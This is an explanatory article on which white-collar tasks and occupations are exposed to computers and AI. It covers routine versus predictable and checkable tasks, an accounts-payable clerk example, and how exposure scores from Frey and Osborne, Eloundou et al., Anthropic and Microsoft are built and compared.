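# AI and Routine White-Collar Work: Which Jobs Are Exposed, and What Competition from Machines Does to Pay and Employment

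## What is routine office work, and why did computers take it over first?

White-collar work is paid work that people do mainly with information, usually at a desk. The term covers clerks, bookkeepers and secretaries as well as accountants, lawyers, analysts and managers. Much of this work follows patterns. For each invoice, for example, somebody checks it against an order, enters the amount in a ledger and schedules the payment. Computers have taken over a growing part of such work since the 1970s, and in the 2020s artificial intelligence (AI) began to do office tasks that older software could not handle. Economists who study what competition from machines does to pay and employment still rely heavily on concepts they developed for the earlier wave of computerization.

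### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The most important of these concepts is the task, a single piece of work such as matching an invoice to an order. An occupation is a bundle of tasks that the same person does. Economists who take the task approach first ask which tasks a machine can do, then what happens to the person who used to do all of them.

Computers took over only part of the work of accounting clerks. *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson's study of four decades of change in US occupations, lists recording transactions, reconciling bank statements, identifying discrepancies and compiling tables among the clerks' core tasks. As computers became cheap, programmers turned more and more of these procedures into code. Clerks still had to solve problems and make decisions that required specialised knowledge. The occupation shrank, but its average pay rose.

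A machine substitutes for workers when it does a task in their place, and complements them when it makes their own contribution more valuable. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) gives the self-checkout machine that replaces a cashier as an example of substitution, and the autopilot that works alongside a pilot as an example of complementarity. The same program can substitute for some workers while complementing others. *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* (Autor, 2022) notes that the spreadsheet let financial analysts run faster and deeper analyses. It may well have replaced routine bookkeepers in the same years.

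### Following explicit rules

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) explains which tasks computers can do, and most later work builds on its answer. It begins with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from programs on punched cards. One surviving program, for a silk portrait of the inventor, has more than 10,000 cards. Like the loom, modern computers carry out stored instructions that specify unambiguously what the machine does in each contingency. Both machines also work on symbols, such as holes in a card or binary numbers.

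Autor and his co-authors called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. The word is a little misleading, since a routine task in this sense need not be dull or frequent. A bank clerk who deciphered scrawled handwriting on cheques all day was doing non-routine work, because nobody at the time could write down the rules for reading it. Calculating the interest on ten thousand accounts is routine, however much arithmetic it takes.

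They combined this distinction with a more familiar one, between cognitive tasks, which deal with information and people, and manual tasks, which deal with physical things. The table gives their examples and predictions, along with an office example for each kind of task.

| Kind of task | Published examples | An office case | Predicted effect of computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service | Posting payments to a ledger | Substantial substitution |
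| Non-routine cognitive | Testing hypotheses, legal writing, selling, managing others | Persuading a client to renew a contract | Strong complementarity |
| Routine manual | Picking, sorting, repetitive assembly | Collating and stapling reports | Substantial substitution |
| Non-routine manual | Janitorial work, truck driving | Cleaning the meeting rooms | Little effect either way |

Cleaning is one of the tasks that computers could not do, because it requires judgement. Autor gives the example of a hotel cleaner who finds things on the floor of a guest's room and has to decide that a soda can is probably rubbish but a perfume bottle probably fell there by accident. People make such judgements without effort, but a programmer would struggle to list them all. Cleaning still pays little because most adults can learn it quickly.

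Machines had been replacing repetitive manual labour since the Industrial Revolution, and computers extended this to routine cognitive work. In the nineteenth century, new technology had increased the need for people to process information, and the number of clerks rose quickly. Computers also increased the amount of information processing, but they could do the processing themselves, so they took over calculating, coordinating and communicating work from bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators. Office routines were easy to computerize because the material already consisted of symbols, and a firm that wants a hundred clerks to keep its books in the same way has usually had to spell out the method.

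A machine could take over much of a job without doing everything the worker did. Autor and colleagues point out that cash machines took over many of the functions of bank tellers, although they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation. The real cost of computing power had also fallen more than a trillion-fold, so machines did not have to be clever to be worth using. Autor wrote in 2022 that employers would no longer pay anyone to add up figures by hand or connect telephone calls between exchanges, tasks that had once filled full-time jobs.

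### Why cheap computers helped some office workers

Substitution explains only half of the pattern. To show why the same fall in price should help people who do non-routine work, Autor, Levy and Murnane wrote down a small model of production:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Here Q is output, R is routine work by people, C is computer capital, N is non-routine work, and β is a number between 0 and 1. R and C are added together, so a unit of computing can replace a unit of routine labour. An employer will therefore never pay more for routine work than the equivalent computing costs, and when computing gets cheaper, the wage for a unit of routine work falls with it.

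Non-routine work enters the formula separately, and computers cannot supply it. An extra unit of it adds β × ((R + C)/N)^(1−β) to output. As firms buy more computing, R + C grows, which raises this amount and the wage for non-routine work. For example, a lawyer does better research with a quick and comprehensive search of the literature, and a manager makes better decisions with timely market information. The argument also holds for other equations, as long as computers replace routine work more easily than non-routine work and neither kind of work can fully replace the other.

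The model assumes that workers move from routine to non-routine tasks whenever relative wages make the move worthwhile. In practice, the move may be harder for some workers, such as a 55-year-old bookkeeper.

To test the model, the three economists combined the US Department of Labor's ratings of what each occupation involves with census and survey data on who worked in which occupation between 1960 and 1998. They scored each kind of task on a percentile scale, with the 1960 average set at 50. Routine cognitive work rose to between 52 and 53 during the 1960s, then fell to about 44 by 1998. By the same year, non-routine analytic work had risen to about 59 and non-routine interactive work, such as managing and persuading, to about 62. Routine cognitive work fell more steeply for women, from about 54 in 1960 to about 42 in 1998.

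The timing of the shifts and the industries where they occurred both fit the explanation. The shifts were concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest, and they appeared at all levels of education. Their link with computer use was small and statistically insignificant in the 1960s, before computers had spread. In the 1990s, routine cognitive work within industries fell by about 3.6 points a decade on average, but the estimates imply almost no fall in industries where computer use did not grow. Autor and his colleagues calculated that the model could explain 60 per cent of the shift in relative demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

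This is still a correlation. The ideal experiment, they acknowledged, would compare two identical economies, only one of which had cheap computers. Computer use accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation between industries in how fast routine cognitive work declined in the 1990s, so much of the variation had other causes. But the two rival explanations they examined most closely, rising education and the changing position of women in the workforce, do not account for the main pattern, because the same shifts took place within education groups and within each sex.

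### Knowing more than we can tell

Computers could not take over the non-routine tasks because of a problem that the philosopher Michael Polanyi had described in 1966: "We can know more than we can tell." A skilled driver cannot pass on the skill by explaining the theory of the motorcar. Autor adds the examples of riding a bicycle, making a compelling argument and recognising a friend's face in a baby photograph. Economists call this knowledge tacit, meaning that people pick it up through practice. People write down codified knowledge, such as the rules of double-entry bookkeeping, and teach it formally.

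This is a serious obstacle for a conventional program, because the programmer must usually specify every step, branch and exception in advance. An experienced credit controller may sense from the tone of an email that a customer is about to stop paying, but if she cannot explain how she knows, the programmer cannot write rules for it. Non-routine office work therefore seemed to have two advantages, because employers could not hand it to a machine and the machines they did buy made it more productive.

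Polanyi's point is about what people can put into words, though, so it protects a task from machines only as long as someone has to describe the task to them. The 2003 paper said that non-routine cognitive tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerisation. It mentioned in a footnote that developers were working on neural networks and other software that recognises patterns, which had so far played little part in the computer revolution.

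### The shrinking middle

Clerical jobs had traditionally paid middling wages, so the loss of routine tasks shifted employment from middle-paid occupations towards high-paid and low-paid ones, a change economists call polarisation. Autor shows this pattern in the United States between 1970 and 2016 and in European Union countries between 1993 and 2010, with clerical and administrative support, production and sales among the declining groups. The losses were largest where clerks were expensive. According to *Technology Adoption and the Changing Role and Background of Clerical Workers* (2025), a commentary from the Cleveland Fed, one of the US central bank's regional branches, the share of workers in clerical jobs (a category that includes sales) fell by 6.5 percentage points between 1980 and 2015 in the most expensive third of US metropolitan areas, and by 2.3 points in the cheapest third.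 Accounting software costs about the same in New York as in Billings, Montana, but an accounting assistant costs much more in New York, so a New York firm has more to gain from buying the software. Deming, Ong and Summers (2025), in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, find that the US labour market is no longer polarising, because low-paid employment has also declined and only highly paid employment has grown.

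### Software that learns from examples

Computers can now do both of the "minor undertakings" that the 2003 paper used to illustrate non-routine work, reading a scrawled cheque and driving through city traffic. Nobody worked out the rules people follow in these tasks, but developers now use methods that don't need them.

Autor illustrates the change with the problem of writing software to pick out photographs that contain a chair. If a programmer defines a chair by features such as its legs or back, narrow rules exclude stools and rocking chairs, and broad rules let in tables. With machine learning, the developer instead collects many photographs that people have already labelled. The program predicts a label for each one, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the errors, until the program can label new photographs with high accuracy. Nobody writes down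 what a chair is, and generally nobody can read the rule out of the finished program either. Autor calls this "Polanyi's revenge" because the tacit knowledge is now in the machine. Office work is full of similar judgments, such as whether an email counts as a complaint.

A language model is a program of this kind that developers train on very large amounts of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and each error leads to a small adjustment. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. The finished model can write coherent text in response to a request in ordinary language, so an office worker can ask it to summarise a contract or answer a customer without writing code. As late as 1999, the computer scientist Patrick Winston, whom the 2003 paper quotes, described language programs as "derailed by idioms, metaphors, convoluted syntax, or ungrammatical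 expressions".

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or an accounting system. The model chooses an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the job is finished. If a supplier asks about an unpaid invoice, a language model on its own can draft a polite reply, while an agent can look up the invoice, find that the payment went to an old bank account, and send the reply.

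In response, Autor keeps the idea that jobs are bundles of tasks but gives up the claim that computers can do only the routine ones. He cites a more skeptical economist, Timothy Bresnahan, who argues that the task model is irrelevant to AI and perhaps never fitted earlier technology either. Even on Autor's view the loss is considerable, because economists could use the old definition to identify in advance which tasks were at risk. Without it, researchers have had to rate tasks one by one for what they call exposure to AI.

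AI also affects different workers than earlier computers did. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, describe non-routine cognitive tasks, which economists had considered safe, as the primary frontier of automation. Liu et al. (2025) find that over the last two centuries innovation consistently raised demand for occupations with higher education requirements, higher pay and a larger share of women. They expect AI, which substitutes mainly for cognitive tasks, to reverse all three patterns. This projection concerns relative demand, so the number of analysts could still grow, but more slowly than the number of electricians.

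## What makes work predictable enough for AI to do?

Computers are no longer limited to tasks that can be written as explicit rules, so researchers have looked for other properties that show whether AI can do a task. People often use "routine" for four different properties, and a manager who confuses them will misjudge which work a machine can do.

### Routine, repetitive, predictable and checkable

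Economists call a task routine if somebody can state the rules for doing it. A task is repetitive if people do it often. It is predictable if a person or a program could infer the right output from past examples, even when nobody can state the rules. It is checkable if a good result is easy to recognise, however hard it was to produce.

Ordinary office tasks can have one of these properties without the others. When a small company lays somebody off, a formula in the contract may determine the severance pay. Calculating it is routine, but the company may do so only once in ten years. A credit controller who phones customers about late payments does much the same thing thirty times a day, but no rule or past call determines what to say to a customer who bursts into tears.

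Choosing the right expense account for an invoice marked "sundries, site visit" is predictable. The clerk may not be able to explain her choice, but a program could learn to imitate it from several thousand earlier ones. Finding the cause when the ledger is out by £1,143 is harder to predict, because past errors are a poor guide, and the search may take all afternoon. But anyone can tell when the job is done, because the ledger balances.

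Routine tasks can also be very difficult. In 1988, Richard Susskind, a British specialist in legal technology, built a program with Phillip Capper, then chairman of Oxford's law faculty. It told users when the law no longer allowed them to sue over certain kinds of hidden damage. Susskind (2010), in *Legal Informatics*, recalls that the program led users through a decision tree with over two million possible paths and cut hours of research to minutes. Capper, who had written the first book on the legislation, admitted that the program often did better than he did.

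Conventional programs need rules to follow. Repetition spreads the cost of setting up a system over more cases and produces examples for machine learning. Checkable results help developers, who can train a system by trial and error if a computer can score each attempt, and employers, who can tolerate occasional mistakes if they are easy to spot. An office where nobody reads Finnish, for example, can't easily check a language model's Finnish translation of a letter, even if the translation is very good.

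Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review an experiment in which Korean undergraduates, some with access to ChatGPT, did tasks in reading and writing, mathematics and computational thinking. Access lowered the average mathematics score and did most harm to weaker students, who could not tell a plausible wrong answer from a right one. The model was GPT-3.5, which made many more mathematical mistakes than current models do. Users who cannot check the work still cannot catch the mistakes that current models make.

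### Learning a job from its records

Martin Ford argued that "predictable" describes jobs under threat more accurately than "routine". In *Rise of the Robots*, Ford (2015) asked whether somebody else could pick up your job from a full record of your past work, or become good at it by redoing tasks you have already finished, as students prepare for an exam with practice papers. If so, an algorithm may one day learn to do much or all of the job.

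Ford reasoned that organisations now collect data on nearly every aspect of their operations, so the records a machine would need often already exist. Long training therefore doesn't protect a job. Radiologists, for example, train for at least thirteen years after high school, but he thought it easy to imagine machines doing almost all of their job in the not too distant future.

Ford did not always distinguish "predictable" from "routine" and "repetitive". The same introduction describes most jobs as, on some level, "fundamentally routine and predictable". In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, he asked whether a job was "routine, repetitive and predictable". In *Will the Rise of The Robots Implode the World Economy?*, an interview by Worrall (2015), Ford defined predictable work as work where a person's past actions show what they will do next, and gave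 the example of people who produce the same kinds of reports again and again. That example mixes repetition with predictability. An analyst may write a sales report every Monday for years, but if sales collapse in March for a new reason, the earlier reports do not contain the explanation.

Ford's radiology example has held up in part. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI diagnosed chest X-rays better than about three quarters of radiologists. Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions took longer and were no more accurate on average, and most cases would have gone best with either the doctor or the AI working alone. Reading an image is therefore about as predictable as Ford supposed, but it is only one of a radiologist's tasks.

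His test also depends on what gets recorded. A clerk who settles a query by walking over to the warehouse may leave no record except a corrected number. But the test is now too strict in one respect, because developers train language models on text from a vast range of sources. A model can often draft a passable reply to a complaint without having seen any of the firm's earlier replies.

Richard Susskind and his son Daniel, an economist, argue in *The Future of the Professions* (Susskind and Susskind, 2018) that a machine can match experts without copying how they think. They call the opposite belief the "AI Fallacy". Professionals tend to reason this way when they say that their work depends on judgement, which no record captures. The Susskinds admit that they made the same mistake in the 1980s, when they thought a computer could not beat the world chess champion because a player like Garry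 Kasparov could not have explained how he played. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. It could consider up to 330 million moves a second, while a great human player considers about 100 a turn.

The Susskinds' other main example is a Stanford system that judges from a photograph whether a skin lesion is cancerous, using patterns from 129,450 past cases. They argue that clients ask for judgement because they are uncertain, so the useful question is whether a machine could handle the uncertainty better. Their argument is persuasive where a machine has many past cases to learn from, as with skin lesions, or a clear measure of success, as in chess. It is weaker for a decision such as whether to drop a supplier of thirty years, where there are few precedents and the directors may never agree whether they chose well.

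### How firms make work predictable

Firms can also make their work more predictable by reorganising it. Susskind has described how this happens in law. A Law Society of Scotland report of one of his talks lists five stages: bespoke, standardised, systematised, packaged and commoditised.

An employment contract shows how the stages work. At the bespoke stage, a lawyer writes the contract for one client and never uses it again. At the standardised stage, the lawyer starts from a checklist or template. In a systematised service, software assembles the document and sends out reminders. Once the service is packaged, staff who are not lawyers can issue contracts themselves, without any real legal advice. It becomes a commodity when firms' products no longer differ. According to the Law Gazette's account of Susskind's 2008 book *The End of Lawyers?*, law firms would rather stop at the packaged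 stage, because if two or more of them sell the same online service, competition pushes the price towards the cost of distributing it, which is almost nothing.

Short versions of the scheme tend to leave out packaging, the stage at which the lawyer drops out of the transaction. Susskind's terms have also changed. In *Legal profession is on the brink of fundamental change*, an extract from the 2008 book, he wrote of "a market pull towards commoditisation". The book he wrote with his son in 2015 has four stages: craft, standardisation, systematisation and externalisation, the last of which makes expertise available online to non-specialists. According to the Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Backstory*, the Susskinds now dismiss "commoditization" as an "unhelpful" word.

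*The Death of the Professional*, an extract from Susskind and Susskind's 2015 book, describes professional work turning into checklists, standard forms and online systems. Their 2018 paper adds that professionals often see a piece of work as indivisible. Once it is broken into tasks, many prove fairly simple, and cheaper staff or software can do them. Clients push for this. "Clients don't mind paying for expertise, but not for routine process work," Susskind told the California Bar Journal.

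Standardising work provides rules for conventional software and makes the record of past cases easier to learn from, because similar cases end in similar documents. The Susskinds rely on hundreds of case studies, which show that this change is possible but not how common it is. Susskind conceded in 2010 that the successes were exceptional and that the substantive work of lawyers "has yet to be reconfigured". Language models may make some of Susskind's stages unnecessary, since a model can draft a contract for one client's circumstances without a template.

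### Scoring tasks

Researchers have turned these ideas into scoring systems. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues needed one to compare experiments on AI at work, and they chose four dimensions. A task scores a point on each if the answer is yes:

- **Knowledge requirements:** does it take expertise beyond the first few years of study or professional experience?
- **Clarity of goals:** is the objective ambiguous, or the standard for judging success subjective?
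- **Task interdependence:** do the parts depend on each other so closely that one failure ruins the whole?
- **Context requirements:** does it take extensive materials, several data sources, specialised tools or a lot of background information?

Tasks with three or four points count as complex and the rest as simple. Technical support by live chat scored one point, for context. Drafting contracts, complaints and legal memos scored two, and a management consulting exercise on product innovation and strategy scored three. More than 70 per cent of the experiments used simple tasks, so there is much less evidence about complex ones.

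The second dimension is close to checkability, and it replaces the old distinction between routine and non-routine work. Del Rio-Chanona and her colleagues made the change because AI can handle some non-routine tasks if the goal is clear. They scored the tasks on conceptual grounds, without using the results of the experiments, and left open whether complexity would matter. A low score therefore classifies a task but does not prove that AI can do it.

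In *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, Kim, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) chose three properties from 23 earlier studies of technology and jobs: whether a task is predictable or unpredictable, mental or physical, and individual or collaborative. They took task descriptions from O\*NET, a US database of occupations, and used a language model to find the AI patent whose summary was most similar to each one. They counted only the closest matches as tasks that AI affects. GPT-4o then labelled 1,866 tasks on the three properties, and 24 people labelled a small sample as a check.

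They also divided the patents by their influence on later inventors. An invention counts as disruptive if later patents cite it but not the work it built on, and as consolidating if they cite both, because it then strengthens an existing line of work. To see which patterns could be due to chance, they shuffled the labels 500 times and measured how many standard deviations separated the real figures from the shuffled ones. Chance alone rarely gives a gap of more than about two.

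Tasks that matched consolidating patents were more often predictable, physical and done alone, with gaps of 6.6, 6.7 and 4.8 respectively. Tasks that matched disruptive patents were more often mental, with a gap of 3.8. Kim and colleagues also conclude that disruptive AI affects unpredictable tasks, but that gap was only 1.2, which could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger that consolidating, or incremental, AI went to predictable work.

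This result applies to older AI, since the patents date from 2015 to 2019, before ChatGPT. The study also cannot separate predictable tasks from routine ones, because its predictable category is largely economists' older category of routine tasks, those with "predictable, rule-based procedures".

### Are routine jobs still the most at risk?

German data allow a more direct test. Özgül, Fregin and colleagues (2024), in *High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation*, followed about 3 million workers from 2012 to 2019 through administrative employment records, which leave out civil servants and the self-employed. They grouped occupations by the kind of task that takes up most of the work. They then scored each occupation separately for robots, software and AI, using a measure by the economist Michael Webb that compares job descriptions with patent texts.

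Jobs made up mainly of analytical non-routine tasks, such as planning, analysing and managing, had higher AI scores than routine jobs. Interactive non-routine work, such as marketing and advising clients, scored lowest. AI scores also rose with pay and required skill. Software scores were highest for middle-paid jobs, consistent with the earlier history of clerical work, and robot scores fell steeply as pay rose.

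On this evidence, routine jobs are not the most susceptible to AI, though the finding predates language models. Occupations in business organisation, law and administration had low AI scores, whereas more recent measures put office and administrative work among the most exposed. The software scores do not fit the older theory well either, since analytical jobs scored about as high as routine cognitive ones. Part of the pattern may therefore come from the way patents describe inventions.

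Susceptibility to AI also does not necessarily mean harm to workers. Pay grew about 2.3 percentage points more over the seven years for each additional standard deviation of AI susceptibility. Workers in susceptible jobs were more likely to move into marginal jobs or out of work, but the difference was less than 0.01 percentage points in the most detailed estimate.

Özgul and colleagues think their results fit a different explanation, which Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock put forward in 2018. On this view, what matters is whether a task meets the conditions for machine learning:

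- It has well-defined inputs and outputs, and many past pairs of them exist or somebody could create them.
- It gives clear feedback against a definable goal.
- It does not need long chains of reasoning or a detailed explanation of the decision.
- Some error is tolerable.
- The pattern does not change quickly.
- It takes no special physical skill.

None of the conditions on the list requires anyone to know the rules. Most describe work that is predictable or checkable, but tolerance for error is a separate condition. The condition about reasoning is outdated, because current AI agents can work through problems with many steps.

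Routine office tasks are still exposed, since many of them easily meet these conditions and conventional software can often do them anyway. But a young person choosing between bookkeeping and financial analysis can no longer assume, as the old theory implied, that analysis is safer because it is not routine.

### Six tasks of an accounts-payable clerk

An accounts-payable clerk makes sure that a company pays its suppliers the right amount. The table applies the tests to six of the clerk's tasks in a medium-sized firm, all of them mental rather than physical. The scores are judgements, and would be different for a firm with tidier suppliers or poorer records.

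| Task | Routine | Repetitive | Predictable | Checkable | Complexity (0–4) | Alone or with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice and enter its details | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | Alone |
| Match it to the order and delivery record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | Alone |
| Choose an expense account when there is no order | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | 0 | Alone |
| Find out why an invoice does not match | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | 1 | With others |
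| Confirm a supplier's new bank details | Yes | No | No | No | 0 | With others |
| Settle a dispute over a charge | No | No | No | No | 2 | With others |

Invoice matching passes every test, but AI adds little there, because conventional software can compare three sets of figures. The clerk mostly handles invoices that the software's rules did not cover. If a firm receives 1,000 invoices a month and the software approves 800, the other 200 may take up most of the clerk's time.

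Many exceptions have the same few causes, such as a short delivery, an out-of-date price or a freight charge that nobody mentioned. An AI agent that can read the emails and delivery notes could settle a lot of these, and the result is easy to check because the figures then agree. It would have more trouble where the explanation was only given over the phone. The firm can make such cases more predictable by having clerks write down the reason for each correction. It can also remove some work by refusing invoices without an order number, so that nobody has to guess the expense account.

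Confirming a supplier's new bank details scores zero for complexity and requires only a phone call to the number already on file. But fraudsters make false requests look genuine, so past requests are a poor guide, and the firm may not discover a mistake until the money has gone. The four dimensions of complexity do not include how much damage an error would do. A cautious firm might therefore keep a person on this task long after it has given harder ones to AI.

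The dispute scores two, for its unclear goal and the background it requires, so by the published cut-off it is still a simple task, like drafting a contract. An agent could collect the order, the photographs of the damaged goods and the correspondence, and write a reasonable first letter. Deciding whether to give up £600 to stay on good terms with a supplier is harder. The firm's records show what it paid in earlier disputes, but not whether refusing would have been better.

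## Which occupations are most exposed, and do the rankings agree?

To compare hundreds of occupations, researchers need a standard list of what people in each one do. Most use O\*NET, the US occupations database, to estimate exposure, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. A highly exposed worker may lose her job, or she may do it faster and earn more.

Researchers calculate most exposure scores in much the same way. They take the tasks that O\*NET lists for an occupation and apply a rule to decide whether AI can do or help with each one. They turn the answers into numbers and average them, often giving more weight to important or time-consuming tasks, then rank the occupations by their averages. The rankings differ mainly because researchers choose different rules.

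### Scores from before language models

The best-known forecast came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University in 2013. With help from machine-learning specialists, they labelled 70 occupations as either fully automatable or not. They trained a program to reproduce these labels from O\*NET ratings of how much each occupation required abilities that computers lacked, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. They then used the program to estimate a probability of automation for 702 occupations. Occupations with a probability above 70 per cent employed 47 per cent of US workers. Frey and Osborne thought employers might be able to automate these jobs within a decade or two.

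Frey and Osborne's forecast runs to 2033, but it has done badly so far. US unemployment was lower in 2023 than in 2013. In *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023) compared several scores with records of who received unemployment benefits in each US state between 2010 and 2020. Frey and Osborne's probabilities accounted for 0.1 per cent of the variation. One problem is that they scored whole occupations, although people with the same job title do different tasks. When Melanie Arntz and two colleagues allowed for those differences in 2016, they put only 9 per cent of jobs in 21 OECD countries at high risk. Frey and Osborne also treated originality as a barrier to automation, so they gave computer programmers a probability of only 48 per cent and actuaries 21 per cent.

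Michael Webb, whose scores the German study used, looks at patents instead of asking experts. He takes verb-noun pairs from patent titles, such as "diagnose" and "disease", and measures how often the same pairs appear in an occupation's task descriptions. An occupation scores high if inventors have patented many things that its workers do. Liu et al. use a related method over a much longer period, comparing patents from 1850 to 2024 with the tasks of jobs in each decade, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026).

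Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans base their index on O\*NET, which rates how much each occupation needs each of 52 abilities, from written comprehension to stamina. They listed ten applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, and paid online workers to judge how closely each one relates to each ability. An occupation's index is the average of the resulting ability scores, weighted by how much the job needs each ability. The index is rather coarse, because reading an invoice and reading a legal brief both draw on written comprehension.

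### Counting what a language model could speed up

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) developed the exposure score that most later researchers build on. They took 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from O\*NET and had both human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 judge whether a language model, or software built on one, would let a person do each task in half the time or less without loss of quality. In the most commonly used version, a task scores 1 if the model alone would be enough, one half if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise.

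Suppose an office clerk has ten equally important tasks. A language model could speed up three of them directly, such as drafting routine letters. It could speed up four more, such as updating customers' accounts, if software connected it to the firm's records. It couldn't speed up the other three, such as opening the post, even with that software. The score is (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0) / 10 = 0.5.

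The weight of one half is a compromise, because most of the extra software did not exist in 2023. The clerk would have scored 0.3 if the researchers had ignored the four tasks that needed it, and 0.7 if they had counted those tasks in full. The choice also affects the results for the whole economy. Eloundou and her colleagues estimated that a language model alone could greatly speed up about 15 per cent of US workers' tasks, and that extra software would raise the figure to between 47 and 56 per cent. By the human ratings, 3 per cent of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a model alone, but up to 49 per cent did once the researchers included other tools. Their headline figures were that about 80 per cent of workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19 per cent had at least half. Developers have since built much of the missing software, including agents that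 work in mailboxes and accounting systems, so one half is probably too low now for office jobs.

In *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, Fan (2025) asked a stricter question and got a smaller share. GPT-4o judged whether AI could carry out each of 19,200 tasks and picked about 6,000, or a third. Fan also asked which tasks robots and other machines could do without human help. The total was similar, but those tasks were mostly in manual jobs, while the AI tasks were mostly in jobs that depend on thinking.

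### Measuring what people use AI for

These scores all describe what AI could do, but companies that run AI services can also see what people ask it for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an Economic Index that matches anonymised conversations to O\*NET tasks. The index separates automation, in which someone hands over a task with little further input, from augmentation, in which they use Claude to work on a task together, check something or learn.

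The balance between augmentation and automation has gone back and forth. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) classified 56 per cent of January 2025 conversations on Claude's website and app as augmenting and 41 per cent as automating. Automation was ahead by August, but augmentation led again in November, by 52 per cent to 45. Companies also connect their own software to Claude through a programming interface, or API, often with nobody typing. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77 per cent of this business use was automation. Office and administrative tasks, such as processing documents and managing email, made up 13 per cent of API traffic by November 2025, three percentage points more than in August.

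In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic combined this usage data with the Eloundou scores into a measure they call observed exposure. A task counts only if a language model could in theory speed it up and enough people use Claude for it at work. Tasks that people automate get full weight, and tasks they do with Claude's help get half. The researchers then average across the occupation's tasks, weighted by the time each takes. If enough people used Claude for four of the clerk's seven feasible tasks, automating two and getting help with two, and all ten tasks took equally long, observed exposure would be (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.3.

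Theoretical scores can be much higher than observed exposure. Computer and mathematical occupations score 94 per cent in theory, but their observed exposure is 33 per cent. Office and administrative occupations score 90 per cent in theory. Massenkoff and McCrory cite the task of authorising drug refills, which Eloundou and her colleagues rated as fully exposed but which never appeared in Claude's traffic. The law, the need for particular software or a requirement that a person check the result can all limit use. Thirty per cent of workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, have an observed exposure of zero, but this only means that their tasks were too rare in the data to count.

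Observed exposure is too low because it leaves out people who use ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot instead of Claude. In a survey included in Anthropic's June 2026 report, about 9,700 Claude users estimated how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates were generally higher than observed exposure but lower than the theoretical scores. However, people who use Claude a lot may do jobs, or parts of jobs, that suit it unusually well. About 30 per cent of the respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of US workers.

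Microsoft researchers did more to keep the popularity of activities out of their score. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used about 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. They had GPT-4o match these to 332 work activities that different occupations share. An activity counts as covered if it accounts for at least 0.05 per cent of use, however far above that it is. For each covered activity, the researchers multiply how much it matters in the job, how often Copilot completed the user's task, and how often Copilot could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. If the activity makes up a fifth of a job, Copilot completes the task 80 per cent of the time and it can handle at least a moderate part of the activity in half of the conversations, this adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08 to the job's "AI applicability score".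 The researchers warn that the scores are better for comparing jobs than as absolute figures, because they depend heavily on the 0.05 per cent threshold.

### Where the lists agree and where they do not

The older scores agree very little. Frank and colleagues compared scores from eight sources, covering computers, software, robots and AI, and found that one score accounted on average for only 11 per cent of the variation in another. The closest pair, Webb's scores for AI and software, shared 49 per cent of their variation.

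Recent scores agree much better. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, finds a correlation of 0.83 between the GPT-4 ratings from the Eloundou study and the Felten index, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between Microsoft's score and the Eloundou score is 0.73. On the measure that Frank and his co-authors used, these correlations are about 69 and 53 per cent. Some of this agreement arises because all three scores draw on O\*NET's descriptions of the same jobs.

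The rankings agree on broad groups of occupations but less on individual ones. Computer, office and administrative jobs score high in the Eloundou, Anthropic and Microsoft data, while construction, cooking and cleaning jobs score low. Sales jobs also score high in Microsoft's data. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), which uses Microsoft's newer data from workplace use, gives computer and mathematical jobs a score of 0.64.

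Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, show how much exposure scores depend on who the users are. Computer and mathematical occupations produce 32 per cent of conversations on Claude's consumer service but employ 3.4 per cent of US workers. Food preparation workers produce 0.7 per cent of the conversations but are 8.8 per cent of the workforce. Yin and Ogut therefore recalculated Massenkoff and McCrory's score using each occupation's share of employment instead of its share of conversations. The table shows the results beside Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

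| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability (2013) | Scores based on use of Claude (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 99% | Observed exposure of 67% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | Second on observed exposure; up 145 places in Yin and Ogut's reweighted ranking |
| Computer programmers | 48% | First on observed exposure, at 75% |
| Office clerks | 96% | Up 132 places, to near the top, after reweighting |
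| Cashiers | 97% | Near the top only after reweighting |
| Statistical assistants | 66% | Near the top before reweighting, then down 340 places |

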